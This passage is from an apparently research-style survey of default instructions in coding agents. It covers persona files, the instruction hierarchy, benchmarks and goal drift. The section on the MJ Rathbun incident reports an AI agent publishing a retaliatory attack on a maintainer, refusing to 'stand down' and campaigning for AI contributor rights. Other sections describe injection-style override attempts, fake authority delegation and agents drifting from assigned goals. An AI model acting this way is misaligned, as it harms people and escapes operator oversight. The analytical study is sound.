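| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

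None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment was small, with 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. Khatri calculates that 17 tasks would reveal even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. In the near misses that Khatri inspected, the agents mostly lacked programming skill rather than facts about the project. For example, one task required renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after it had expired.

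Claude Code did seem to respond to a specific warning in one repository's AGENTS.md that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. It started the full suite an average of 2.44 times per run with the file, compared with 3.67 without it, and its average working time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. The comparison covers at most five tasks and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards, so it is suggestive at best. Codex showed no similar reduction.

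Earlier work by Lulla and colleagues, which Khatri summarizes, found that AGENTS.md files reduced running time and the amount of text the agent produced. This conflicts with *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, in which Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. Khatri suggests that the same task may be harder for some agents than for others, and says the first study covered Codex-type agents and the second Claude-type agents. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with two models, and its costs rose too. The contents of the files may explain the conflict better, since a warning about a slow test suite saves work while an instruction to run more tests adds it.

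## What happened when one agent's persona file was rewritten?

Much of the concern about editing persona files comes from one incident in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator later released its SOUL.md, so anyone can compare that file with the default.

### The rejected code and the blog post

The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that Rathbun, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, responded to an issue labeled "Good first issue" by opening a pull request with a minor performance improvement. The code was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

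Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes the post as a 1,100-word attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. On 11 February the agent published a second post, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), which accused Shambaugh of protecting his ego. Its list of next steps included watching whether he "responds or doubles down" and recording future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent later apologized and, in a passage quoted in heise online's *WTF*, promised to read project guidelines more carefully and to focus on the work, not the people.

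Shambaugh also found that the account was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in. The regular activity is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but a person could still have sent it an instruction during that time.

### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies. Scheduled reminders had it look for projects, fix bugs and respond to comments. The operator also told it to blog frequently, so they could read about its work instead of getting messages.

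In the passages Shambaugh quotes, the operator describes supervising the agent little and replying to it in five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they didn't order the attack or read it before publication, and that their only response to the complaints was "you should act more professional".

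Outsiders can't check most of this, because the only activity logs they have are from GitHub.

### The default file and Rathbun's file

Skills421's *An interview with the creator of OpenClaw* (2026) includes a copy of the default SOUL.md posted on 12 February, a day after the attack. The operator may have started from a slightly earlier version, but this copy is close enough to compare.

| Subject | Default in February 2026 | Rathbun's file |
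|---|---|---|
| Identity | Not a chatbot, but "becoming someone" | Not a chatbot, but important and a "scientific programming God" |
| Helpfulness | Give real help and skip filler phrases | Skip filler phrases and just answer |
| Opinions | Having them and disagreeing is allowed | Have strong ones and stop hedging |
| Resourcefulness | Read, check and search before asking | The same, with a swear word |
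| Public actions | Be careful with them, and ask when in doubt | No rule |
| The user's life and belongings | Act like a guest and treat the access with respect | No rule |
| Private information | Keep it private | Don't leak it |
| Messages | Send no half-finished replies, and don't speak for the user in groups | No rule |
| General manner | Concise or thorough as needed, without flattery | A coding agent people would want to use, "good and perfect" |
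| Memory and self-editing | Update the files, and tell the user about changes to this one | The same, word for word |

Rathbun's file also had new instructions to be brief, be funny, swear when it fits, call out mistakes, support free speech, and refuse to back down. The last begins "Don't stand down" and tells the agent not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you".

The biggest change was to situations that no specific rule covers. Under the default file, an agent unsure about a public action should ask. Rathbun's file had a section called "The Only Real Rule", which forbade being an asshole and leaking private material, then added "Everything else is fair game." An agent in doubt about a public post could take that as permission.

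The rewritten file kept the default's passages on memory and self-editing intact, along with much of its structure, so it still looks like OpenClaw's template. But none of the text of the default's cautions about public actions remained, which a simple count of shared text would miss.

### OpenClaw's own rewriting prompt

Most of the harsher tone can be traced to the "Molty prompt" in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*. Users can paste the prompt's eight instructions into an agent to have it rewrite its own SOUL.md. Six of the nine "Core Truths" in Rathbun's file match instructions in this prompt, some almost word for word. These six cover answering without filler, strong opinions, brevity, humor, calling things out and swearing. A seventh, on resourcefulness, comes from the default. The other two, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", appear in neither the prompt nor the default.

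The Molty prompt may also explain some of the deletions. Its second instruction is to delete every rule that sounds corporate, meaning any that "could appear in an employee handbook". The rules about being careful with public posts and asking when in doubt fit that description, so a model following the prompt could easily remove them, even if the user only wanted a livelier assistant.

This explanation has two gaps. The available copy of the guide dates from May 2026, three months after the attack, so the page may not have existed when someone edited Rathbun's file. The prompt itself could still be older. A note in OpenClaw's guide corrects a version in which the file name SOUL.md had become a web link, which suggests that someone copied the prompt from a site that creates links automatically. Rathbun's file also lacks a sentence about 2 a.m. conversations that the prompt says to add verbatim,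 so either the agent skipped it or someone changed the file later.

One odd sentence in Rathbun's file suggests that a model did the rewriting. The prompt, written from the user's point of view, includes the line "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so." Rathbun's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", although the rest of the file addresses the agent as "you". A model could have turned a user's request into its own promise, but the operator could also have copied the sentence from another user's file.

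The guide warns people to keep operating rules in AGENTS.md and to make sure the tone suits any public replies. But the prompt's instruction to delete rules has no exception for safety. OpenClaw's current template has a link to the guide near the top, for anyone who wants "a sharper version".

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) later placed coding agents on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. The agents' SOUL.md combined the default's opening with the Molty prompt's lines on strong opinions, humor and swearing. The agents climbed hills, stacked blocks and drew patterns. They had no internet access and nobody to argue with, so the experiment can't show whether these lines make an agent more hostile when someone rejects its work.

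### Who wrote the new lines?

When an agent edits SOUL.md, as the default encourages, the change becomes an instruction in later sessions. An agent that adds "have strong opinions" may then write more combative posts, get more combative replies and decide that it needs a tougher rule. Small edits could add up to a large change without anyone planning it.

As a safeguard, the default instructs the agent to tell the user about any change. This depends on the agent reporting the edit and the user paying attention, but Rathbun's operator had set things up to avoid getting messages. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator says they can't tell which model "introduced or modified some of these lines", and singles out "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". They had connected the agent to Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, early on and assume some of the drift happened there.

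Shambaugh considers whether the operator wrote the file largely as published or the agent changed it over time. For the first explanation, he points to errors that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment". For the second, he points to the invitation for the agent to edit the file and to the many lines that read like AI writing. The Molty prompt weakens the evidence from the AI-like lines, because a model could have written them in a single rewrite that the user requested.

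The two lines that the operator can't account for look more like the operator's work than the agent's. The one on free speech contains the misspelling "ammendment". In Shambaugh's copy of the file, the "Don't stand down" line has curly apostrophes, while all the other lines have straight ones. Shambaugh notes elsewhere that the operator's post has curly apostrophes and the agent's posts have straight ones. The apostrophes are weak evidence here, since the operator used several models and some models also produce curly ones. The operator also has a reason to play down their part.

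The agent can't settle the question either. In a later post about its configuration, it wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." It started each session with only the memories in its files, so it would know who wrote a line only if a file recorded it. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked for the file's history. A dated copy of each version, together with the session logs, would probably have answered the question, and OpenClaw's guide recommends versioning persona instructions.

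Researchers have already taken precautions against drift. Wilson and colleagues didn't let any of their thirteen OpenClaw agents write to SOUL.md, and cited Rathbun as a documented case of personality drift. The citation overstates the evidence, because drift is only one of Shambaugh's two explanations. But the precaution makes sense, because if an agent rewrites its persona partway through an experiment, the experiment no longer tests the original persona. Cloos and colleagues instead ended their file with an instruction not to modify it. An agent can disobey that instruction, but without write permission it couldn't change the file through its normal tools.

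### Shambaugh's odds

Who wrote the file is a separate question from who decided to publish the attack. For the second question, Shambaugh gives these odds:

| Explanation | Odds |
|---|---|
| The agent acted autonomously, without the operator ordering or approving the post | 75% |
| The operator directed the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| A human posed as an agent, or prompted the text in an ordinary chat | 5% |

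The 75% covers both explanations of the file, and he doesn't divide it between them. He thinks it most likely that the operator supplied several lines, the agent made some edits, and nobody specifically ordered the retaliation.

His evidence for autonomy includes the long run of activity, the speed of the research and writing, and factual errors typical of a model. The agent also said that its operator's corrective guidance came only after the attack. That statement deserves little weight, because the agent claimed in the same exchange to have deployed itself.

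The main reason for doubt is that the operator is anonymous and could have invented both the story and the file. The agent's own blog post contains a matching SOUL.md, except for the last several lines, but the operator also had access to the blog. For the 5% case, Shambaugh notes that this kind of attack had not happened before and cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity.

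These judgments all come from the target of the post. Still, they imply a one-in-four chance that a human ordered, approved or wrote it, in which case the persona file may explain very little.

### Would the default have prevented the attack?

Shambaugh can easily see how an agent told to have strong opinions, be resourceful and call things out would write such a post. He finds it remarkable how ordinary the file is, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. If the operator's account is true, the case shows that a deployed agent can do real harm with a plain-English persona that many users might consider harmless.

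The case doesn't show that the edits caused the harm. The default persona file already included resourcefulness and opinions, and a commenter on Hacker News points out that people have long written angry posts after open-source projects rejected their contributions. A model trained on those arguments might write a similar post even if its persona had little influence. The operator also doesn't know or hasn't disclosed which model wrote the post, and models differ greatly in how they behave in OpenClaw.

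Keeping the default might have made little difference, because its rule to ask before acting publicly applied only when the agent was in doubt, and the operator kept telling it not to ask. The current wording covers only public actions "nobody asked for". It would arguably have been even weaker here, because this operator had asked for frequent blog posts, including ones documenting the agent's dealings on GitHub. OpenClaw's July 2026 template still had the older cautions, so the maintainers relaxed them at least five months after the attack.

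Requiring the operator to approve each post would have been a stronger safeguard, because the agent could not have published until the operator responded. But an operator who answers "respond how you want" might have approved the post without reading it.

We can't calculate the size or persistence of an effect from one incident, and nobody knows how many agents with similar files had their code rejected and did nothing. A better test would give many agents the same rejection, some with the default SOUL.md, some with Rathbun's, and some with Rathbun's plus the deleted cautions. If restoring the cautions prevented most attacks, the deletions would matter more than the new lines about strong opinions and standing firm. The test would need several models and a private copy of GitHub, so no real maintainer became a target.

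### Was the fixed Safety section in force?

OpenClaw's fixed Safety section doesn't depend on SOUL.md, but the maintainers introduced it only on 31 January 2026, 11 days before the second post. Rathbun's model would have received it if the operator had installed a version with that change, but Shambaugh's account doesn't give the version. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a paper on an agent model that runs on a user's own device, includes an example OpenClaw prompt with similar safety text. That prompt dates from October, so it doesn't show what Rathbun received in February.

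Even if the section was in force, it didn't clearly forbid the attack. An agent with "no independent goals" arguably shouldn't be building a case for AI contributor rights. But the section's ban on manipulating people applies to attempts to expand the agent's access or disable safeguards, and none of its three lines mentions insulting or defaming a stranger. The default SOUL.md's rule about public actions came closer to covering the blog post, but both the operator and the agent could edit that file.

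## Which instruction wins when a default meets a contrary one?

If Rathbun's SOUL.md had kept the rule to ask before acting in public, that rule would have conflicted with the operator's instructions not to ask. Model developers try to settle such conflicts in advance by training models to rank instructions by source.

### How the instruction hierarchy works

The instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's instructions, and the model should follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues, which put system messages first, user messages second and tool results last. OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user. If a system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234 and a user asks for it, the model should refuse.

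The main purpose of this ranking is security. A company with a customer-service bot doesn't want a stranger to cancel its rules by typing "ignore your instructions". It also helps a model keep its system prompt secret and disregard commands hidden in material it reads.

Guo and colleagues define the ranking with sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses allowed by the role in position i, counting down from the top. The set of acceptable responses then shrinks one role at a time:

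Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

A lower-ranked instruction therefore applies only where it is compatible with every instruction ranked above it. If the system message requires JSON, a structured data format, and the user wants the answer in French, the model should produce JSON with French text. If the user wants an ordinary paragraph instead, no response can satisfy both instructions, and the model should keep to JSON. Taken literally, the formula would discard a user's whole message when only part of it conflicts, but the model should ignore only that part.

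Many default rules avoid the conflict through their wording. Codex's ban on `git reset --hard` has an exception for users who clearly ask for the command, so an agent that runs it on request obeys both the default and the user. The ranking matters for defaults without such an exception.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Each task in Guo and colleagues' training set has a high-ranking message, a blank for a lower-ranking one, and a short Python program that checks the answer. For example, one high-ranking message requires the word "kiwi" in the response. During training, a second model, the attacker, writes a message to fill the blank. It tries the message on the model in training, receives the result of the check, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final version several times and earns a reward for answers that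 pass.

The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure usually means that the model ranked the instructions wrongly, not that it lacked the ability. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that is not confidential according to the higher-ranking message. Refusing these counts as a failure, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing anything that mentions a password.

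Guo and colleagues use Python programs because models can learn to exploit the weaknesses of an AI judge. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found another problem with AI judges. When they compared two answers to conflicting instructions, they tended to prefer the one that followed the user and violated the system prompt. On examples from an older benchmark with many such conflicts, most judges did worse than random guessing. Training a model on their preferences could teach it to put the user's instructions above the system prompt.

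Other developers build the training data differently. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes HieraSuite, a dataset that uses written grading criteria to improve a model's answers before training on them. The paper's own method runs Python versions of two text-processing instructions to produce a pair of answers for the model to learn from.

OpenAI's training set made a clear difference to GPT-5-Mini:

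| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the system message over the user | 84% | 95% |
| Follows the developer message over the user | 83% | 95% |
| Follows the system message over the developer | 86% | 86% |
| Answers harmless requests that look forbidden | 79% | 100% |
| Beats OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |

The model got better at following rules when users contradicted them, but not at following OpenAI's system messages when developers contradicted them. Making it less accommodating may have lowered its chat score, though the training could also have changed its style in other ways. The harmless requests in the table resemble the training tasks. On a separate test of unnecessary refusals, the score fell only from 91% to 90%.

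A model scores well on these tests mostly by continuing to follow a higher-ranked rule. People who customize an agent also need it to recognize when it should set a default aside.

### Who may change a default

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI (2025) set out these levels in the October 2025 version:

| Level | Who supplies the instructions | What can override them |
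|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec itself | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or a system message | Root rules and OpenAI's system messages |
| Developer | Whoever builds the application | Root and system rules |
| User | The person using it | Root, system and developer rules |
| Guideline | OpenAI, in the Spec | Any instruction, or just the context |

When two messages at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. The Spec also has user-level defaults, such as objectivity, that users and developers can override only explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these defaults shouldn't change just because the model infers what someone wants to hear.

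In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the developers.

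In a revision that matters for agents, OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects, such as deleted files and sent emails, from the root level to the user level. An explicit instruction can now override it, at least on paper. A framework's default prompt normally has developer authority, so a maintainer who writes "don't stop to ask" may also weaken caution that OpenAI trained into the model. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

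Other rules are harder to override. The 2025 Spec forbids a model, at the root level, to pursue self-preservation or accumulate resources as goals of its own. OpenClaw's Safety section overlaps with much of this rule, but removing the section from an agent running on an OpenAI model would leave the model's training in place. Such a rule is a hard norm, which a model tends to follow even without the prompt. A preference about code comments is a soft rule, which the model learns only from its prompt.

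Anthropic ranks instructions less formally. According to its Claude Code documentation, moving an instruction out of the system prompt and into a user message makes it count only slightly less. This small difference and the instruction to the model that CLAUDE.md overrides default behavior suggest that Anthropic wants project owners to be able to change most of its coding defaults.

### Why the ranking is less clear in agents

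The hierarchy fits a company's chatbot well, because the developer and the user are different people and the developer has reason to distrust some users. Someone who installs OpenClaw is usually both developer and user. OpenAI acknowledges that a model in an API application cannot detect whether there is a separate end user. If instructions are ranked by role alone, a maintainer's default text outranks the owner's chat messages. The owner can fix this by editing the prompt, but many people would expect a plain request to be enough.

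Harnesses also complicate ranking by role because they put their own text and project files in user messages. The 2025 Spec allows for this by defining the user role partly as "a catch-all for data". Claude Code usually puts reminders containing CLAUDE.md inside a user message, but with some models it sends them as separate system messages. Switching models can therefore change the rank of the same project rule.

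Paixão and colleagues point out that tool definitions have no message role, such as system or user. Yet they contain default rules, like Claude Code's instructions for commits, and neither the user's request nor the system prompt clearly outranks those rules.

The line introducing CLAUDE.md creates another problem because it appears in a user message but is meant to override text in the system prompt. Guo and colleagues' tests include a similar attack, in which a fake system message delegates authority to the attacker. The sentence in Claude Code's prompt about where reminders come from should help the model distinguish the legitimate line from such an attack. A model trained strongly against these attacks might still be wary of a legitimate project file, especially if a replacement prompt has removed that sentence. That is a guess, since the benchmarks below don't test it.

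### How often models follow the system prompt

On IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, models' performance dropped sharply when system messages, user messages, conversation history or tool results conflicted with one another. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little.

Newer models do better, though they vary widely. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system rule and a user's request, with five runs of each. In one type of test, the system prompt bans a word, and the user either asks the model to say it or makes an innocent request that invites it, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the banned word is "example".

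On average, the models followed the system rule in 84.6% of the conflicts. McCauley and colleagues also varied how firmly the prompt stated the rule. The hardened version added an instruction to ignore override attempts and other clauses, such as restrictions on encoded text.

| Model | All system–user conflicts | Direct requests, plain rule | Direct requests, hardened rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
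| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% | 85.2% | 93.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 73.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 33.1% | 70.6% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% |

Hardening a rule with clauses written to defend it raised average compliance by 14.9 points. This seems to contradict the IHEval result, but IHEval tested older models, and its prompts stated the general ranking of instructions rather than defending a particular rule.

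The benchmark has no runs without the system rule, so it can't measure persistence directly. If the models would nearly always grant a direct request when no rule forbids it, and nearly always obey the rule when the user doesn't object, a plain rule's persistence against such a request would be about 0.78. It would be close to 1 for GPT-5.4 and only about a third for Qwen 3 235B.

An even stricter version of the rule specified exactly how the model should refuse. Average compliance fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. A pass now also required the scripted refusal, so the models weren't necessarily breaking the original rule more often.

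Compliance also depended on the type of rule. Models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time and followed formatting and wording rules 84.5% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5% of cases but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. A developer who wants a read-only agent should therefore remove or block the tools that make changes rather than rely on the prompt to forbid them.

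*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user over formatting, wording and style. Some models favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and for the rest it made no difference which one an instruction came from. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight.

When the system prompt and the user conflicted, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, usually followed the user. Researchers could predict from the model's internal activity which instruction would win. By altering that activity, they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, though they tried this on only four conflicts. OpenClaw and OpenCode let people choose among many models, so two users with the same default prompt could have one agent that follows it over the user's instructions and another that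 does the opposite.

In each of these experiments, following the system prompt counts as the correct answer. That is reasonable for a rule protecting a password, but for a default about tone, the agent with the higher score could be more annoying to use. In the tests, the user also plainly challenges the rule in a single message, whereas a coding agent may have to apply a default buried in a long prompt to a request that never mentions it. The models in the table are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and newer ones may score higher.

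### Contradictions inside a default prompt

The hierarchy doesn't determine which instruction wins when two at the same level conflict. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) looks for such conflicts in the default prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. For Claude Code 2.1.50, Mason split the prompt and tool instructions into 56 blocks, labeled what each block required or prohibited, and compared blocks on the same subject.

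This produced 21 problems:

| Type of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use the to-do list tool, but never use it while making a commit |
| Overlapping rules | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it appears in three places |
| Unclear priority | 2 | Advice to run steps in parallel, next to a commit procedure with a fixed order |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools, while another rule bars using the command line for file operations |

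Mason rates the four contradictions as critical. The wording is incompatible, with "ALWAYS use" in the general instructions and "NEVER use TodoWrite" in the commit instructions. But a person would probably read the ban as an exception for commits, and a capable model may do the same. A wrong choice would also do little harm, since the agent would either update a to-do list unnecessarily or fail to update it. The hidden dependency could waste more time if the agent needs to change a file and there seems to be no permitted way to do it.

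The overlapping rules are harmless while the copies agree, but they cause problems when a maintainer edits one copy and forgets the others, or when a user trying to cancel the rule contradicts only one copy.

Mason also had a series of language models read each of the three agents' prompts and note anything interesting. This produced 116 findings for Claude Code, 15 for Codex and 21 for Gemini CLI. The Codex findings included that the prompt calls the agent both "GPT-5.2" and "Codex CLI", and that it allows only one plan step at a time although the tools can run in parallel. Most of the problems in Gemini CLI's prompt were between modules, the pieces of text that the program assembles into the prompt when it runs.

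These counts don't show that Claude Code has the worst prompt. Its prompt was three to four times as long as the others, and Mason had ten models examine it, compared with two for Codex and three for Gemini CLI. Mason also enabled every optional section of Gemini CLI's prompt, so users may never have received that exact combination. In an October 2026 correction, Mason acknowledged that no person had recorded a verdict on each of the models' findings. The correction didn't change the prompt measurements.

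Mason's analysis also doesn't show what the agents did. *Imperative Interference* (2026), which reuses the same 56 blocks, notes that *Arbiter* identifies contradictions but doesn't measure runtime behavior. It classifies 22 blocks as removable without breaking the tools or the security policy. Deleting one side of a contradiction in those blocks and counting how often the agent's actions change would show whether the conflict matters.

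Contradictions are cheap to find. A program that checks for rules on the same subject could have caught 20 of the 21 problems without a language model, and the model readings cost $0.27 in total, excluding one covered by a subscription. Maintainers could easily run such checks before each release.

### The effect of many instructions

A long prompt can cause failures even when none of its instructions conflict. Suppose a model follows any single rule 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It will follow every rule in about 90% of runs when 10 rules apply to the task, but in only about 37% when 100 apply.

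That calculation assumes that each rule stays as reliable as before. Paixão and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models followed instructions less reliably when given more instructions or longer input. They also cite a study of 35 Qwen Code releases, all with the same model, in which the text processed per task rose by about 70% without a matching improvement in the tasks solved. The whole harness changed over those releases, so the prompt may account for only part of the increase.

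Small numbers of rules don't seem to be much of a problem. Guo and colleagues' training tasks combine up to six constraints, and GPT-5-Mini learned to satisfy nearly all of them. Having the whole manual in the prompt didn't clearly hurt the agents in Huyut's simulated bank either. A default prompt is often much longer than that manual, but most of its rules apply only sometimes. For example, guidance on commits rarely competes with anything while the agent is reading a file.

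Irrelevant instructions are better to remove than long ones. Anthropic warns that most of Claude Code's prompt is about coding, and that in research or content agents this guidance competes with the instructions those agents need. Removing the coding guidance may help if the developer keeps the accompanying safety rules.

### A comment rule, a project file and a user request

Suppose a team uses a version of Claude Code whose default forbids adding code comments unless asked. The team's CLAUDE.md requires a comment on every public function, and a user asks the agent to write a public function that reads dates. The table gives the likely result for this case and three variations.

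| Default | Project file | User's request | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments unless asked | Comment every public function | Write the function | Comments |
| No comments unless asked | Comment every public function | Write it without comments | No comments |
| Match the existing code, which has few comments | Comment every public function | Write the function | Comments |
| Never comment, and ignore requests to do so | None | Write it with comments | Usually no comments |

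In the first case, the project file can count as a request, so there may be no conflict for the hierarchy to resolve. The harness also includes an instruction that the file overrides defaults, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally follow such files. Text in a user message carries slightly less weight, but this is unlikely to reverse the result.

When the user asks for no comments, the request agrees with the default but conflicts with the project file. Under OpenAI's rule for messages at the same level, the user's request would win because it came later, and Claude will probably behave similarly. This prediction is less certain because none of the benchmarks above tests a conflict between a project file and a user's request. The user may have forgotten the team's policy, so a good agent would leave out the comments and mention the conflict.

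The third default, close to Claude Code's current one, has no exception for requests. But "match the existing code" is mild guidance and the team's rule is more specific, so the agent will probably add the comment, though perhaps a shorter one than the team wanted.

The last default resembles the hardened rules in *IH-Benchmark*, which Claude Opus 4.6 upheld against direct requests 98.8% of the time. The user would probably have to edit the prompt to get a comment. This default has the same role and position as the first and differs only in wording. For code comments, the exception "unless asked" is clearly better. For a rule against deleting backups, maintainers might reasonably want the hardened version, even though it would sometimes frustrate an owner who wants them deleted.

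## Do default instructions lose force over long runs?

An agent can follow a default instruction at the start of a session and break it an hour later, even though nobody has contradicted it and the harness still sends it with every request. Researchers call this gradual departure "drift." Drift differs from losing instructions when a harness summarizes the history, because the model still receives the full text.

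Drift means that an agent becomes more likely to break a rule as a run goes on. A late violation can also happen without drift. If an agent breaks a rule 2% of the time whenever the rule applies, the chance of at least one violation over 50 such occasions is about 64%, even though the agent is as reliable at the end as at the beginning. An experiment therefore has to compare the violation rate early in a run with the rate later on.

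### Why an instruction might fade

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a typical case from OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The system prompt tells the agent to run the tests after every edit. The agent does this for the first few turns but stops after 20 tool calls. Bui consistently observed similar failures in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, but gives no counts.

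Bui attributes the weakening of default instructions to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text as it produces new text. As file contents and command output accumulate after the instructions, the model has much more text to weigh alongside them, most of it more recent.

Imitation is another possible cause. Models tend to continue patterns, and the history of a long run consists largely of the agent's own actions and their results. If the agent skips the tests once, later requests contain an example of skipping them. The same tendency could preserve a rule, since an agent that has run the tests after 20 edits has 20 examples of doing so.

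In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) attribute drift to temporary subgoals that displace the overall goal. In one of their examples, a search agent identifies the actress it needs with its first search, then runs three more searches about the same film. In a coding agent, the subgoal of getting a test to pass might similarly displace a rule against editing the tests.

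If drift comes mainly from the amount of text, irrelevant padding should produce it, whereas if it comes mainly from imitation, the content of the history should matter more than its length.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested both predictions with an agent that managed a fictional investment firm's portfolio. The system prompt gave it one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then traded stocks for many simulated quarters while receiving emails and news articles that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to adopt it.

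Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its goal. Then:

drift = φ without pressure − φ under pressure

An agent that put 80% of its budget into matching stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero.

All four models tested, from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families, drifted to some degree. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Also telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely nearly eliminated the drift.

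In a harder test, the agent's instructions were to pursue profits first and switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse the agents handled the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of history. The agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

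To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, which suggests that length was not the main cause. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense. The more nonsense replies the history contained, the more the agents drifted.

This weakly favors imitation. An agent that copies nonsense can't use its trading tools and automatically gets a high drift score, so the test doesn't show that imitation makes an agent adopt a different goal. A repeated token may also be easier to ignore than real files and logs. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

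### How newer models fare

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted during 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini still drifted with the same prompt. That prompt was even more explicit than the strong version from 2025, which may explain some of the improvement, but it doesn't explain the gap between old and new models.

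After a first phase of 32 quarters, the newer models consistently recognized that the goal had changed, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B often failed to carry out the change.

In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal without announcing the change in a new message. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

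The old goal was no longer in the system prompt, so only the history could have kept those agents pursuing it. This is better evidence than the nonsense test that past actions influence behavior. It also means that a user who edits an agent's instructions mid-session may continue to get the old behavior, even when the harness sends the new text.

How well a model follows the instruction hierarchy doesn't reliably predict whether it will drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it often drifted in the harder tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user in such conflicts but remained stable under gradual pressure from emails and news.

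A trading goal is quite different from a coding default. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case with OpenCode in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They put a rule in AGENTS.md, which OpenCode adds to the system prompt, and gave the agent 12 coding tasks in random order. Some versions of the code also contained comments with arguments against the rule.

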